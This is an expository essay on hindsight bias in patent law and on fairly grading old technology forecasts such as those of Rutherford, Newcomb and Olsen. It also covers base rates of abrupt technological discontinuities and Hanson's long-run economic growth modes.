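In *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), the law professor Gregory Mandel (not the Mandel who studied Canadian intelligence forecasts) reported the first experiment on hindsight bias in patent law. He gave law students about a page on a technical problem and the existing technology. The two problems he used came from patents that had gone to court. One was how to teach baseball pitches without a coach for each player, and the patented answer was a ball with the finger positions marked on it. The other was how to give a fishing lure a salty taste, and the answer was to put salt in the plastic.

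Students in the foresight groups read only about the problem and the existing technology, then said whether a solution would be obvious to a skilled person. Students in the hindsight groups also read a short description of the invention. *Not So Obvious after All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012) reports that 24% of the foresight group and 76% of the hindsight group thought the baseball solution was obvious. For the lure, the figures were 23% and 59%.

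Mandel, in *A Nonobvious Comparison*, gives slightly different numbers. He puts the hindsight figure for the lure at 54%, and the baseball figures at 34% in foresight and 71% in hindsight after combining the original results with those of an identical second study. By either set of figures, learning the answer raised the share who called the invention obvious by at least 31 percentage points. *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), a patent blog's summary of the 2006 article, adds that people who called the invention obvious were more confident if they had seen it.

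Mandel also tested the remedies that American courts had developed. Some participants received jury instructions that warned them about hindsight bias and told them to avoid it. Others followed the Supreme Court's framework by identifying the existing technology, how the invention differed from it and the level of ordinary skill in the field. Neither remedy significantly reduced the bias.

Part of the reason may be that people cannot set aside what they know when they judge how something seems to someone who does not know it. Mandel describes an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythms of well-known tunes and expected listeners to recognise half of them, but the listeners recognised 3%. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and could not imagine how the taps sounded without it.

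Judges make the same mistake. In 1966 the Supreme Court considered a plough whose inventor had rearranged its parts. The new arrangement apparently let the shank bend along its full length. The Court held that a skilled person who knew such bending was useful would immediately have thought of the same rearrangement. But Lunney and Johnson point out that this knowledge came from the invention itself. Later in the same opinion, the Court warned against hindsight.

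### Whether hindsight can be useful

Lunney and Johnson object to calling Mandel's result a bias, because a bias is a departure from the right answer and a gap between two groups does not show which group is closer to it. The foresight groups were law students with a page of notes, who may have overestimated the difficulty of problems in a field they did not know. Learning the solution could have helped students understand the existing technology as a skilled person would. Mandel had also changed the question slightly, from whether a solution was obvious to whether this particular one was.

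They then ran their own survey, in four versions, about an inexpensive toothbrush that would clean between the teeth as well as floss and behind them as well as an ultrasonic brush.

| What respondents had read or done | Share who called the solution obvious |
|---|---|
| Read about the problem and existing products | 48% |
| Also read the actual solution | 70% |
| Read four possible solutions, without knowing which was real | 38% |
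| Wrote down their own idea, then read the same four | 58% |

Lunney and Johnson think the people who first wrote down an idea came closest to how a skilled person would approach the problem. That group's 58% was not significantly different from the 70% in full hindsight, so Lunney and Johnson suggest that hindsight may correct an error instead of causing one. But 58% is closer to the 48% in foresight. The significance tests they report are consistent with groups of about fifty people, small enough that a ten-point gap could easily be chance. The survey therefore can't show whether foresight or hindsight gave the better answer.

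The answers were also unstable. When people read four possible solutions without first writing their own, 90% called the first one on the list obvious and only 6% the last. Among those who had written something down, 48% called the last one obvious.

Even so, Lunney and Johnson are right that some later information helps. In 1897 an appeals court admitted that an improvement to the sewing machine now looked very simple, but upheld the patent because many skilled mechanics had worked on such machines for twenty years without thinking of it. Their failure is evidence of how hard the problem was, and it does not depend on how simple the answer looks to a judge.

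Their idea of the right answer does not suit old forecasts, however. They want patent decisions to give inventors just enough reward to do the work, so it makes sense to ask how hard an invention turned out to be. To judge a forecaster, we need to know what the forecaster could have found out at the time.

### Unfamiliar fields and written history

Hindsight bias may be worse for the inventions that were hardest to foresee. In *The Road Not Taken*, Tan (2023) argues that inventors in an unfamiliar field face many possible paths and have little evidence about which will work. Once one path has succeeded, patent examiners struggle to see why anyone would have preferred another. Tan tested this with accepted and rejected patent applications, including some in which the examiner found the invention obvious but reversed that finding after the applicant objected. The results suggest that examiners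 are more likely to overestimate how obvious an invention was when the inventor had moved into less familiar technology.

A reversal does not prove that hindsight caused the original rejection, because examiners may know less about unusual fields and learn something from the applicant's reply. But if Tan is right, later readers will be especially unfair to people who failed to predict an unprecedented technology.

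Most people learn about old inventions from written histories, so it matters whether hindsight bias gets into them. Wikipedia stores every version of an article, so researchers can compare what its editors wrote before and after an event. An early comparison found hindsight bias in articles about disasters but in no other category, such as elections. *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2019) then examined a single state election. People who answered questions before and after the result showed hindsight bias, but the Wikipedia article did not.

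Writing therefore doesn't always preserve hindsight bias, and rules that require reliable sources may help keep it out. Disasters may be an exception because people feel a strong need to explain them. An article that contains the bias can pass it on to readers, even those who already knew about the event. None of this research covered inventions, but a history of the aeroplane resembles an article about a disaster in one respect. Its author sets out to explain how the event came about and has little reason to describe the evidence that it wouldn't happen.

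### Rutherford on atomic power

The physicist Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a speech in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The next day's *Times* reported him as saying that splitting atoms was "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and that anyone who looked to it for power was talking moonshine. The science writer Matt Ridley includes the remark in a list of very stupid things said by very clever people.

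Rutherford had good evidence about the method he was describing. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in his laboratory, had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. A successful hit released about 17 million electronvolts, and the proton carried only half a million or less. But even at the highest voltages, only about one proton in 100 million split an atom. The beam therefore used roughly three million times as much energy as it released:

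(100,000,000 × 0.5) / 17 ≈ 3,000,000

His wider claim was weaker. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in the same laboratory in 1932, and neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, read about the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, which could keep itself going if an element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Szilard didn't know of any such element, and chemists in Berlin did not discover the splitting of uranium until December 1938. The first reactor ran in 1942.

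In 1933 it was reasonable to doubt that atomic power would arrive within ten years, because nobody knew of a reaction that could provide it. But ruling it out forever was unreasonable, because the neutron, which could enter the nucleus easily, had been discovered only a year earlier. Rutherford may have been less certain than he sounded. Maurice Hankey, a senior British official, later recalled that Rutherford had privately advised him to keep an eye on the subject because it might matter for defence. Because Hankey was recalling this after the event, it is weaker evidence than the newspaper report.

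### Newcomb and Wilbur Wright on flight

Newcomb's argument against flying machines was partly mathematical. If a builder doubles every dimension of a machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so a machine that can carry a person is harder to keep up than a small model. This is correct, but lift also increases with the square of speed, as experimenters already knew. The larger machine can support itself by flying about 41% faster:

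8 = 4 × (speed ratio)², so the speed ratio is √2, or about 1.41

If the two machines are equally efficient, the larger one also needs about 41% more power for each kilogram. That is a serious demand on an engine builder, but meeting it does not require a new metal or a new force.

In October 1903 Newcomb raised another objection in the magazine *The Independent*, asking how an aeroplane could stop, since it would fall as soon as it lost its speed. Otto Lilienthal had landed gliders in Germany about 2,000 times before a crash killed him in 1896. That year Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Newcomb's city of Washington, flew an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile.

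Newcomb also had good reason to doubt that useful flight was close. Langley's full-size machine fell into the Potomac River on its first launch that October and again in December, nine days before the Wright brothers flew. But Newcomb's claim that useful flight needed some fundamental discovery was poorly supported even then, and he could have learned this by studying the gliders and the model.

In a speech in Paris in 1908, Wilbur Wright, one of the best-informed people in the world on flight, confessed that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. His pessimism was reasonable, because their glider that summer had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. But that autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested up to 200 wing shapes and found out what was wrong with their figures, so his forecast was out of date by the end of the year.

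Wright's prediction is less well documented than Newcomb's, because we know it only from what he said years later. In legal testimony he remembered it differently, saying he had predicted that men would fly but not in the brothers' lifetime. The two versions are close, since he was 34 in 1901.

People can misremember a forecast even when nobody knows the outcome. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on hindsight bias, describes a survey about Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared in March 2014. Days afterwards, people put the probability that a technical failure had caused a crash at 21% on average. A year later, with the plane still missing, the same 58 people remembered their average estimate as 41%. Another group, asked for their current opinion instead, had moved from 20% to 50%. People had changed their minds and believed they had held something close to their new opinion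 from the start.

### Ken Olsen and the home computer

Ken Olsen founded Digital Equipment Corporation, one of the largest computer makers of the 1970s. Ridley quotes him as writing in 1977 that nobody would need a computer in their own home. People usually trace the remark instead to a talk he gave that year to the World Future Society in Boston, and they know it from later reports of the talk.

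Olsen later said he had meant a central computer that would control things like the lights and heating in a house. He said he had no objection to personal computers, and his own family used computers at home. He gave this explanation after the quotation had embarrassed him, so he had a motive to favour the kinder reading. But the idea of a computer that managed the house was common when he made the original remark.

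If Olsen was dismissing computer control of the household, he was largely right for decades, and many homes still have no such system. If he was dismissing personal computers, he was wrong, and there was already some evidence against him, since Apple, Commodore and Tandy all began selling ready-made home computers in 1977. Even then, a sceptic could fairly have asked what most families would do with one. The forecast often appears in lists of expert mistakes, but a careful reader should not judge it right or wrong without the full text of the talk.

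### Two predictions of radical change that failed

Thomas Edison told the *New York Dramatic Mirror* in July 1913 that books would soon be obsolete in schools. He said that pupils would learn from films instead and that the school system would change completely within ten years. Edison had helped to invent the motion picture and had an interest in selling films. He was right that films could teach many subjects, but schools still taught from books in 1923.

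Edison had no comparable knowledge of how schools work. Buying projectors, making films for each subject and retraining teachers would all take time, and a pupil can reread a difficult page more easily than rewatch part of a film. An informed teacher could have made these objections in 1913. Edison could reasonably have expected films to become a useful addition to lessons, but not to replace books in ten years.

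The other prediction was about nuclear power, which Rutherford had dismissed. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would probably have electricity at home "too cheap to meter". Work had just begun on the first large American nuclear power station. He gave no date more exact than the next generation, and households still pay for electricity by the unit.

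Anyone could have noticed the forecast's weakness at the time. Even if the fuel had been free, customers would still have had to pay for the power stations and the wires to their homes. Some later readers think Strauss meant nuclear fusion, which the commission was then researching in secret, but the same objection applies.

Strauss also predicted much longer lives in the same passage. American life expectancy has since risen from about 70 years to about 79, so he was at least partly right. People mostly quote the prediction that failed, just as they quote the failed "moonshine" remark from Rutherford's speech. Readers who know only those quotations will think both men were worse forecasters than they were.

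### How the outcome changes the grade

In one of Baron and Hershey's experiments on outcome bias, participants read about a surgeon who decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision better when they read that the man survived than when they read that he died. Most also agreed that the outcome should not affect their rating.

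Courts have the same difficulty when they judge accidents. *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes an experiment in which some people decided whether a city should pay staff to tend a bridge, and others acted as jurors after an accident and decided whether it should have. The jurors estimated that the accident had been significantly more likely than the first group did. The accident does not mean the city should have paid for staff if the danger beforehand was too small to justify the expense.

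Szilard's story shows how much a forecaster's reputation can depend on the outcome. He had the right idea in 1933, but he spent years testing the wrong elements. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to give up his secret patent on the chain reaction because his experiments had failed. That same month the chemists in Berlin found that uranium splits. If no element had behaved as he hoped, a reader today might think he had ignored Rutherford's advice and wasted five years, even though his reasoning in 1933 would have been just as good.

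A forecast that comes true looks obvious partly because readers now know which of its assumptions held. Szilard's and Strauss's forecasts both had gaps when they were made. Szilard's depended on an element nobody had found, and Strauss's on cheap construction. The first gap now seems like a detail someone was bound to fill in, and the second like wishful thinking. Szilard's forecast was still the better one, because he named the condition that had to hold and tested it.

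### Ridley's puzzle

Ridley says that innovations look inevitable afterwards, yet he finds almost no predictions of great ones, a paradox he says he has not resolved. Several people often invent the same thing independently. He counts 21 people with good claims to inventing the light bulb and argues that we would still have light bulbs if any one of them had taken up something else, which implies that the bulb was predictable. He served on a House of Lords committee whose 2018 report on AI, published four years before ChatGPT, never mentions large language models.

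Part of the answer is that an invention can be likely even if each inventor's chance is small. Suppose that each of 21 independent inventors had a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then:

1 − 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.89

Removing one inventor lowers the chance that someone succeeds only to 88%. A well-informed observer could have been confident that someone would make a light bulb without being able to say who, when or with what material.

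An invention's aim, the means of achieving it and what people later do with it can each be hard to foresee. In *The Non-Obvious Problem*, Mandel separates inventions with a surprising aim, such as Post-it notes, from those whose aim is obvious but whose means are not, such as an HIV vaccine. The aim of the light bulb was clear, and several inventors had working lamps before Edison, but their filaments soon burned out. Everyone who spent years on the problem was in effect predicting that it had a solution. The predictions Ridley finds missing, such as the profitability of search engines, the rise of social media and the use of DNA in criminal trials, mostly concern what people would do with a technology once they had it.

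Searching old documents for modern terms makes predictions look rarer than they were. An expert in 2018 could have expected software that wrote fluent prose without calling it a large language model, so the absence of that term is weak evidence that nobody predicted the technology. A fair search would look for descriptions of what the technology would do, though it might still find very few.

Simultaneous invention is also weaker evidence of predictability than it seems, because it is subject to the same selection effect as lists of mistaken dismissals. We notice that many people were working on the light bulb because one of them succeeded. Many people also worked at the same time on machines that never ran, so a crowd of inventors shows only that a goal looked attainable, not that it was. The number of people with a good claim to an invention also depends on how it is defined. If a lamp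 must last long enough to be useful, that number falls well below 21.

Ridley argues that knowledge is scattered among many people, so no single expert can see how they will use a technology. He adds that small events can have very large consequences, and that people tend to overestimate the effect of a new technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, an observation he credits to the computer scientist Roy Amara. These are good reasons to doubt detailed forecasts of how people will use an invention. But they do not justify his conclusion that no one is an expert on the future, since some forecasters have good records on shorter-term, better-defined questions.

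### A fair way to grade an old forecast

Grading an old forecast fairly requires its full text and date. Ridley quotes Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, as saying in 2007 that the iPhone had no chance of "any significant market share". That is hard to grade because he could have meant almost any number. In the same interview, however, Ballmer suggested that Apple might get 2% or 3% of the mobile phone market, a figure that can be checked and was far too low. If there is no text from the time, as with Wright and Olsen, the grade should be provisional or withheld.

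The date also determines which evidence counts. A grader should list what the forecaster knew or could easily have found out, including reasons to expect a different outcome, and leave out everything discovered later. For Rutherford, the list includes the neutron but not the splitting of uranium.

A forecast should also be compared with the alternatives available at the time, not with what a modern engineer would say. Those alternatives include other informed people's forecasts, a prediction that nothing will change, and any other technology that might have served the same purpose. Newcomb looks no worse than Wright on timing, but worse than the glider builders on whether a machine could land.

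Most old forecasts don't state a probability, so the grade can depend on the number a reader supplies. Suppose a grader treats Rutherford's "moonshine" as a forecast about the ten years after 1933. His Brier score (lower is better) is 0.98 if the word means a 1% chance and 0.81 if it means 10%. Rutherford gave neither a number nor a deadline, so a fair grader would show both readings. The economist Paul Krugman's 1998 forecast is easier to assess because it included a date and a comparison, though no probability. He wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

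A prediction's reasoning and result should get separate grades. Rutherford's prediction was wrong, but his reasoning about proton beams was fairly good. Strauss did poorly on both in predicting the price of electricity. A single grade would also hide cases where a forecaster was right for bad reasons.

Graders should judge the reasoning before they learn the result. In *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel recommends splitting patent decisions into stages so that people decide what was obvious before they see the invention. He calls this the only known way to eliminate the hindsight effect. For old forecasts, a researcher could remove the names, mix fulfilled predictions with failed ones from the same year, and give graders only the evidence from that time. Lunney and Johnson did something similar when they hid the real toothbrush among three that nobody had made.

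Before marking a forecast about a famous case such as the aeroplane, a grader can at least write down how things might have gone differently. The researcher should also choose forecasts by a fixed rule, such as taking every prediction in one book or magazine, because famous quotations have already been selected by outcome.

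## How often technological trends have broken abruptly

Records of technical performance are a better guide than famous quotations to how often sudden change happens. Researchers have used these records to count how many trends jumped far ahead of their earlier course. A forecaster can use such a count to set a starting probability that doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is absurd.

### Measuring a single jump

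The most detailed count comes from AI Impacts. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers chose a metric, gathered the record values and judged whether progress before each new record looked linear or exponential. They then measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled.

One of the metrics was the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic, counting any craft that could have carried one. From 1841 to 1909, passenger steamships held the record and raised it from 10.98 to 26.06 knots, as their owners competed for an unofficial title called the Blue Riband. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots.

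Earlier rate: (26.06 − 10.98) / 68.1 ≈ 0.2214 knots a year

Progress in the jump: (106 − 26.06) / 0.2214 ≈ 361 years

Discontinuity, after subtracting the ten years since the 1909 record: 361 − 10 = 351 years

This calculation assumes that ships were gaining a fixed number of knots each year. If their speed was instead growing by a fixed percentage each year, the same flight was only about 101 years ahead of the trend, which barely counts as a large discontinuity.

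AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* lists six jumps of at least ten years on this metric.

| Year | Craft | Knots | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | 5.8 | 1,465 |
| 1884 | Steamship *Oregon* | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | Alcock and Brown's bomber | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
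| 1957 | R-7 missile | about 10,000 | about 500 |

The largest jump in the table, Columbus's faster second crossing, is the least meaningful because there was hardly any earlier trend to break. He crossed faster partly because his crew had experience and, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* points out, because he was trying to reach a place he knew was there. The missile's jump is much more certain, even though nobody is sure how fast the R-7 flew. AI Impacts estimates that the jump would fall below a hundred years only if the missile had travelled at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have dropped into the sea.

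### The results for 38 trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. The table gives the totals. A researcher used judgement to decide whether a jump was robust, meaning a clear departure from the earlier trend.

| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one | Events responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial (10 years or more) | 88 | 20 | 63 |
| Large (100 years or more) | 39 | 15 | 29 |
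| Robust, of either size | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 | 10 |

One event can break several trends, so there are fewer events than discontinuities. Alcock and Brown's flight, for example, broke trends for both passengers and weapons. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused large, robust jumps.

| Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
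|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 |
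| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | About 130 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several of these had little practical effect. The first transatlantic telegraph worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

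Some famous inventions left no clear break, so how revolutionary an invention sounds is a poor guide to whether any particular measurement jumped. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, partly because the previous drug also worked, though it was horrible to take. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend, but that trend was unreliable, and American cotton production was already growing just as fast before the gin. After the printing press, the time book production took to double fell from 104 years to 43, but the jump in production was not much bigger than others in nearby centuries.

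### Whether anyone could have seen the jumps coming

Some of the breaks followed from trends that were already visible. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it had been able to cross the Atlantic. But no aeroplane could yet fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. Aircraft got faster for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic speed record, and when they could fly far enough, the record reflected all that progress at once.

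The ballistic missile is a purer example of this. It coasts for most of its flight, so it can cover a long distance only by travelling very fast. Grace estimates that a missile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, which was hundreds of years ahead of the aircraft trend in the late 1950s. Someone could have predicted a large jump from rocket speeds, but not from the transatlantic record alone.

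Other breaks depended on new physics. Researchers had slowly raised the highest known superconducting temperature since 1911, and they took the leading theory, published in 1957, to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and a related one passed 90 kelvin the next year. Physicists had been wrong to doubt high temperatures even though their doubts rested on a Nobel Prize-winning theory, which is far better evidence than a feeling of absurdity.

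The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun seem to have had a more ordinary cause, which was that someone with money wanted an extreme machine that nobody else had thought worth building. Nobody could have foreseen that decision from trends in the technology alone.

### Why the counts are not base rates

AI Impacts found large, robust breaks in 12 of 38 trends, but this isn't the chance that an ordinary trend will have one, because it had looked specifically for abrupt change. It gathered about ninety suggestions of possible breaks from readers, friends and a public bounty, searched online for graphs with sudden jumps, and then studied the trends with usable data. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound on how common breaks are in similar trends. The bound is loose partly because the researchers examined some trends only for short periods and may have missed breaks outside them.

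The number of jumps counted also depends on the curve fitted to the data. The tonnage of Royal Navy battleships had eleven jumps of 10 to 100 years if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one fits a hyperbola. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent investigation by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, shows the same problem with record times for travelling round the world. A flight in 1931 was 11 years ahead of the trend if progress is measured in days saved, and 40.5 years ahead if each halving of the time counts equally. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead by the first measure and 27.5 by the second. Counting days saved gives a poor long-run forecast because it eventually predicts negative travel times.

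Sempere also measured the *Great Eastern* by its length and got 41 years, a tenth of AI Impacts' figure. Besides using a different metric, he counted the years until someone built a longer ship, whereas AI Impacts calculated how far the ship was ahead of past progress. An observer could have made AI Impacts' calculation in 1858, but nobody could have known Sempere's figure until 1899.

The rate of discontinuities also depends on the type of metric. AI Impacts separated product features, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to what the product is for and from scientific records. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 metrics averaged 0.7. A forecaster who uses the first group's rate to predict the second will expect far too many discontinuities.

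### A survey of fifty technologies

To reduce this selection bias, Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He thought 19 probably had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called the discontinuities in 12 of those 19 big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. The 12 were aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and PCR (a method of copying DNA).

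This sample is much closer to what a base rate requires, but the judgements are more subjective. Sempere worked mostly from encyclopaedia articles instead of measured trends, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. The list also favours technologies that mattered, because people don't usually write histories of the others. One exception is perpetual motion machines, which he put among the 18.

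Sempere thought twelve of the 50 technologies had plausibly made big jumps. He guessed that a third of these jumps would prove large and robust if someone collected the data, which would be four of the 50, or 8%. As a rough check, a researcher from AI Impacts noted that the group had studied seven of the twelve and found large, robust breaks in three. If the same share of all twelve held up, about five of the 50 would qualify, or 10%. Seven cases are too few to distinguish 8% from 10%.

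### Which metrics matter

Sempere's critics disputed his choice of measurements more than his facts. One argued that abrupt breaks are easy in things that few people are trying to improve. Petroleum use may have jumped in the 1850s, but people wanted light and heat, and a jump in the use of one fuel does not show a jump in either. Similarly, another critic pointed out that computing power per dollar grew at practically the same rate before and after engineers invented the modern type of transistor in 1959.

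A third critic thought the exercise close to useless. He argued that a researcher with enough archives and hindsight can find some measure on which almost anything rose smoothly. He wanted to know whether a change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it, and asked whether progress in large ships had looked continuous to the Aztecs.

That objection identifies a real gap between a smooth graph and a society that sees a change coming, but it doesn't make the counts useless. It means that a forecaster has to say in advance which measurement would matter and to whom. Without that step, the chance of finding a break depends on how many measurements one is willing to consider. If 20 independent metrics each have a 0.1% chance of a break per year, the chance that at least one breaks within ten years is 18%:

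1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

The chance for any one metric chosen beforehand is only 1%. Real metrics often move together, so the true chance for the group would be lower than 18%.

### Rates per technology and per year

Sempere also estimated how long discontinuities take to arrive. Excluding printing, the big discontinuities he identified came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. From this he estimated a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that have a big discontinuity at some point. The next table compares his figures with those of AI Impacts.

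| What counts as a break | Share that ever break | Chance per year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: large and robust, all trends | 32% | 0.1% | 1% |
| AI Impacts: large and robust, only trends that had one | 100% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Sempere: big in his judgement | 24% | 0.24% | 2% |
| Sempere: likely to prove large and robust | 8–10% | 0.1% | 1% |

The close match between the two sources is weaker evidence than it appears, because one of Sempere's inputs was a guess and AI Impacts' trends are not a random sample. The AI Impacts figure of 0.1% is an average of each trend's rate. Pooling the years from all the metrics instead gives about 0.02%, because a few trends with thousands of poorly recorded years then dominate the total.

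The modern rate is probably higher than 0.1%. Eleven of the 14 large, robust discontinuities came after 1800. If all 38 trends had complete records from 1800 to 2018, the rate would be 0.13% per trend per year, and many of the records are much shorter, which makes the rate higher. But the rate doesn't seem to have kept rising. Seven of the nine events that caused robust breaks since 1900 had happened by 1960.

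Abrupt breaks account for a larger share of a trend's progress than of its duration. Large and robust jumps contributed an average of 14% of a trend's total progress, or 38% among trends that had at least one such jump. Someone who extrapolates a trend will be right in nearly every year but may still miss much of the eventual change.

A break may also make further fast progress more likely. Grace noticed that the growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those such a change coincided with a discontinuity. The record superconducting temperature, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. She described the pattern as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a trend break should not assume that the trend will return to its old pace.

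### Growth modes in the world economy

There are far fewer examples of transformations of the whole economy than of advances in a single technology, such as a record-breaking bridge. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried to describe two million years of these transformations with one equation. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study of long-run growth published by the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, credits him as the first to examine economic output, instead of population, over such a long period.

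Hanson's simpler model adds together several economies, each growing at its own constant rate. At first the fast-growing ones are too small to notice, but each eventually overtakes the one before it:

world output = A × 2^(t/230,000) + B × 2^(t/860) + C × 2^(t/58) + D × 2^(t/15)

Here t is time in years, A to D set the starting sizes, and the number under each t is a doubling time. Hanson could not easily explain the term that doubles every 58 years, which seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry. His preferred model drops that term and adds a number that controls how gradually one mode replaces another.

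| Mode | Doubling time, simple model | Became largest | Doubling time, preferred model | Became largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unexplained | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the preferred model, farming replaced hunting fairly sharply, but industry is taking over so slowly that it became the larger part only in 2020. A change can therefore multiply the growth rate more than a hundredfold without a sudden jump in output.

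Hanson then asked what would follow if the next mode resembled the earlier ones. Each had grown roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as its predecessor, counting the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting. Dividing 6.3 years by those factors gives an economy that doubles about every one to two weeks. The date was much less certain. His preferred model put the next transition in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on what he assumed would stay constant. The first two dates had already passed without such a transition when he revised the paper in 2000.

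He tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simple model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold. This is a fair test of whether the equations can follow a mode that has already begun, but it provides little evidence about whether they can predict a new one.

A harder test would place the forecaster in 1700, using the simple model's figures. If farming had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting, 8.7, it would have given way around the year 2780:

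8.7 × 860 − 4,700 ≈ 2,780

The model dates the actual change to 1730. If the new mode had sped up growth as much as farming did, the economy would have started doubling about every three years, which it has never done. Someone extrapolating from the pattern would have been right that another acceleration was possible, but wrong about its date by a thousand years and about the new growth rate by a factor of at least five.

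Two transitions, or three if the growth of brains is counted, are too few to establish a rate. If events happen at random and two have occurred, the usual 95% range for the expected number runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold spread. Hanson's doubling time for hunting rests largely on two rough estimates of prehistoric population, and his figures for output before modern times assume a fixed relationship between population growth and income. Other economists fit the same history with a steadily accelerating curve that has no separate growth modes.

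*A Note on Historical Economic Growth* finds no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern, but still calls Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. Hanson wrote in the abstract of a later version of his paper that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. The evidence supports about that much and no more, because the two earlier accelerations show that growth need not continue at today's pace but give almost no information about the next few decades.

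### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo expected

None of the three most famous economists who lived through the start of the last transition expected what followed. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engine went into commercial use. He thought trade and the division of labour would make Britain richer, but that every country would eventually approach the limit set by its soil, climate and situation. He also reported that people did not expect Britain's population to double in less than five hundred years. It doubled between the censuses of 1801 and 1851.

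In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population would always tend to outgrow the food supply and keep most people near subsistence. In 1817 David Ricardo expected a growing population to push farmers onto poorer land, which would raise the cost of food and squeeze profits until investment stopped. He thought better machinery and farming could delay this, but not indefinitely.

The economic historian E. A. Wrigley argued in *Continuity, Chance and Change* (1988) that this pessimism was a sound conclusion about the economy they knew. Nearly all food, clothing, fuel and building material came from the land, and the supply of land was fixed. Coal removed the limit by providing energy that did not have to be grown. Britain had burned coal for centuries, so the three economists knew about it, but they did not see what it made possible.

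Growth figures would not have helped them much, even if anyone had collected the data. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output per person grew by well under 1% a year until about 1830, seven years after Ricardo died. Modern readers know which of the changes around him continued, so they can easily think he overlooked something that only became clear later.

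Three famous men are too few to represent informed opinion, and some of their contemporaries were more hopeful. Malthus wrote his essay partly against the Marquis de Condorcet, who expected science to raise harvests and lengthen lives without any fixed limit. Condorcet predicted the next two centuries more accurately, though he argued from the general progress of knowledge rather than from developments in British mines and mills.

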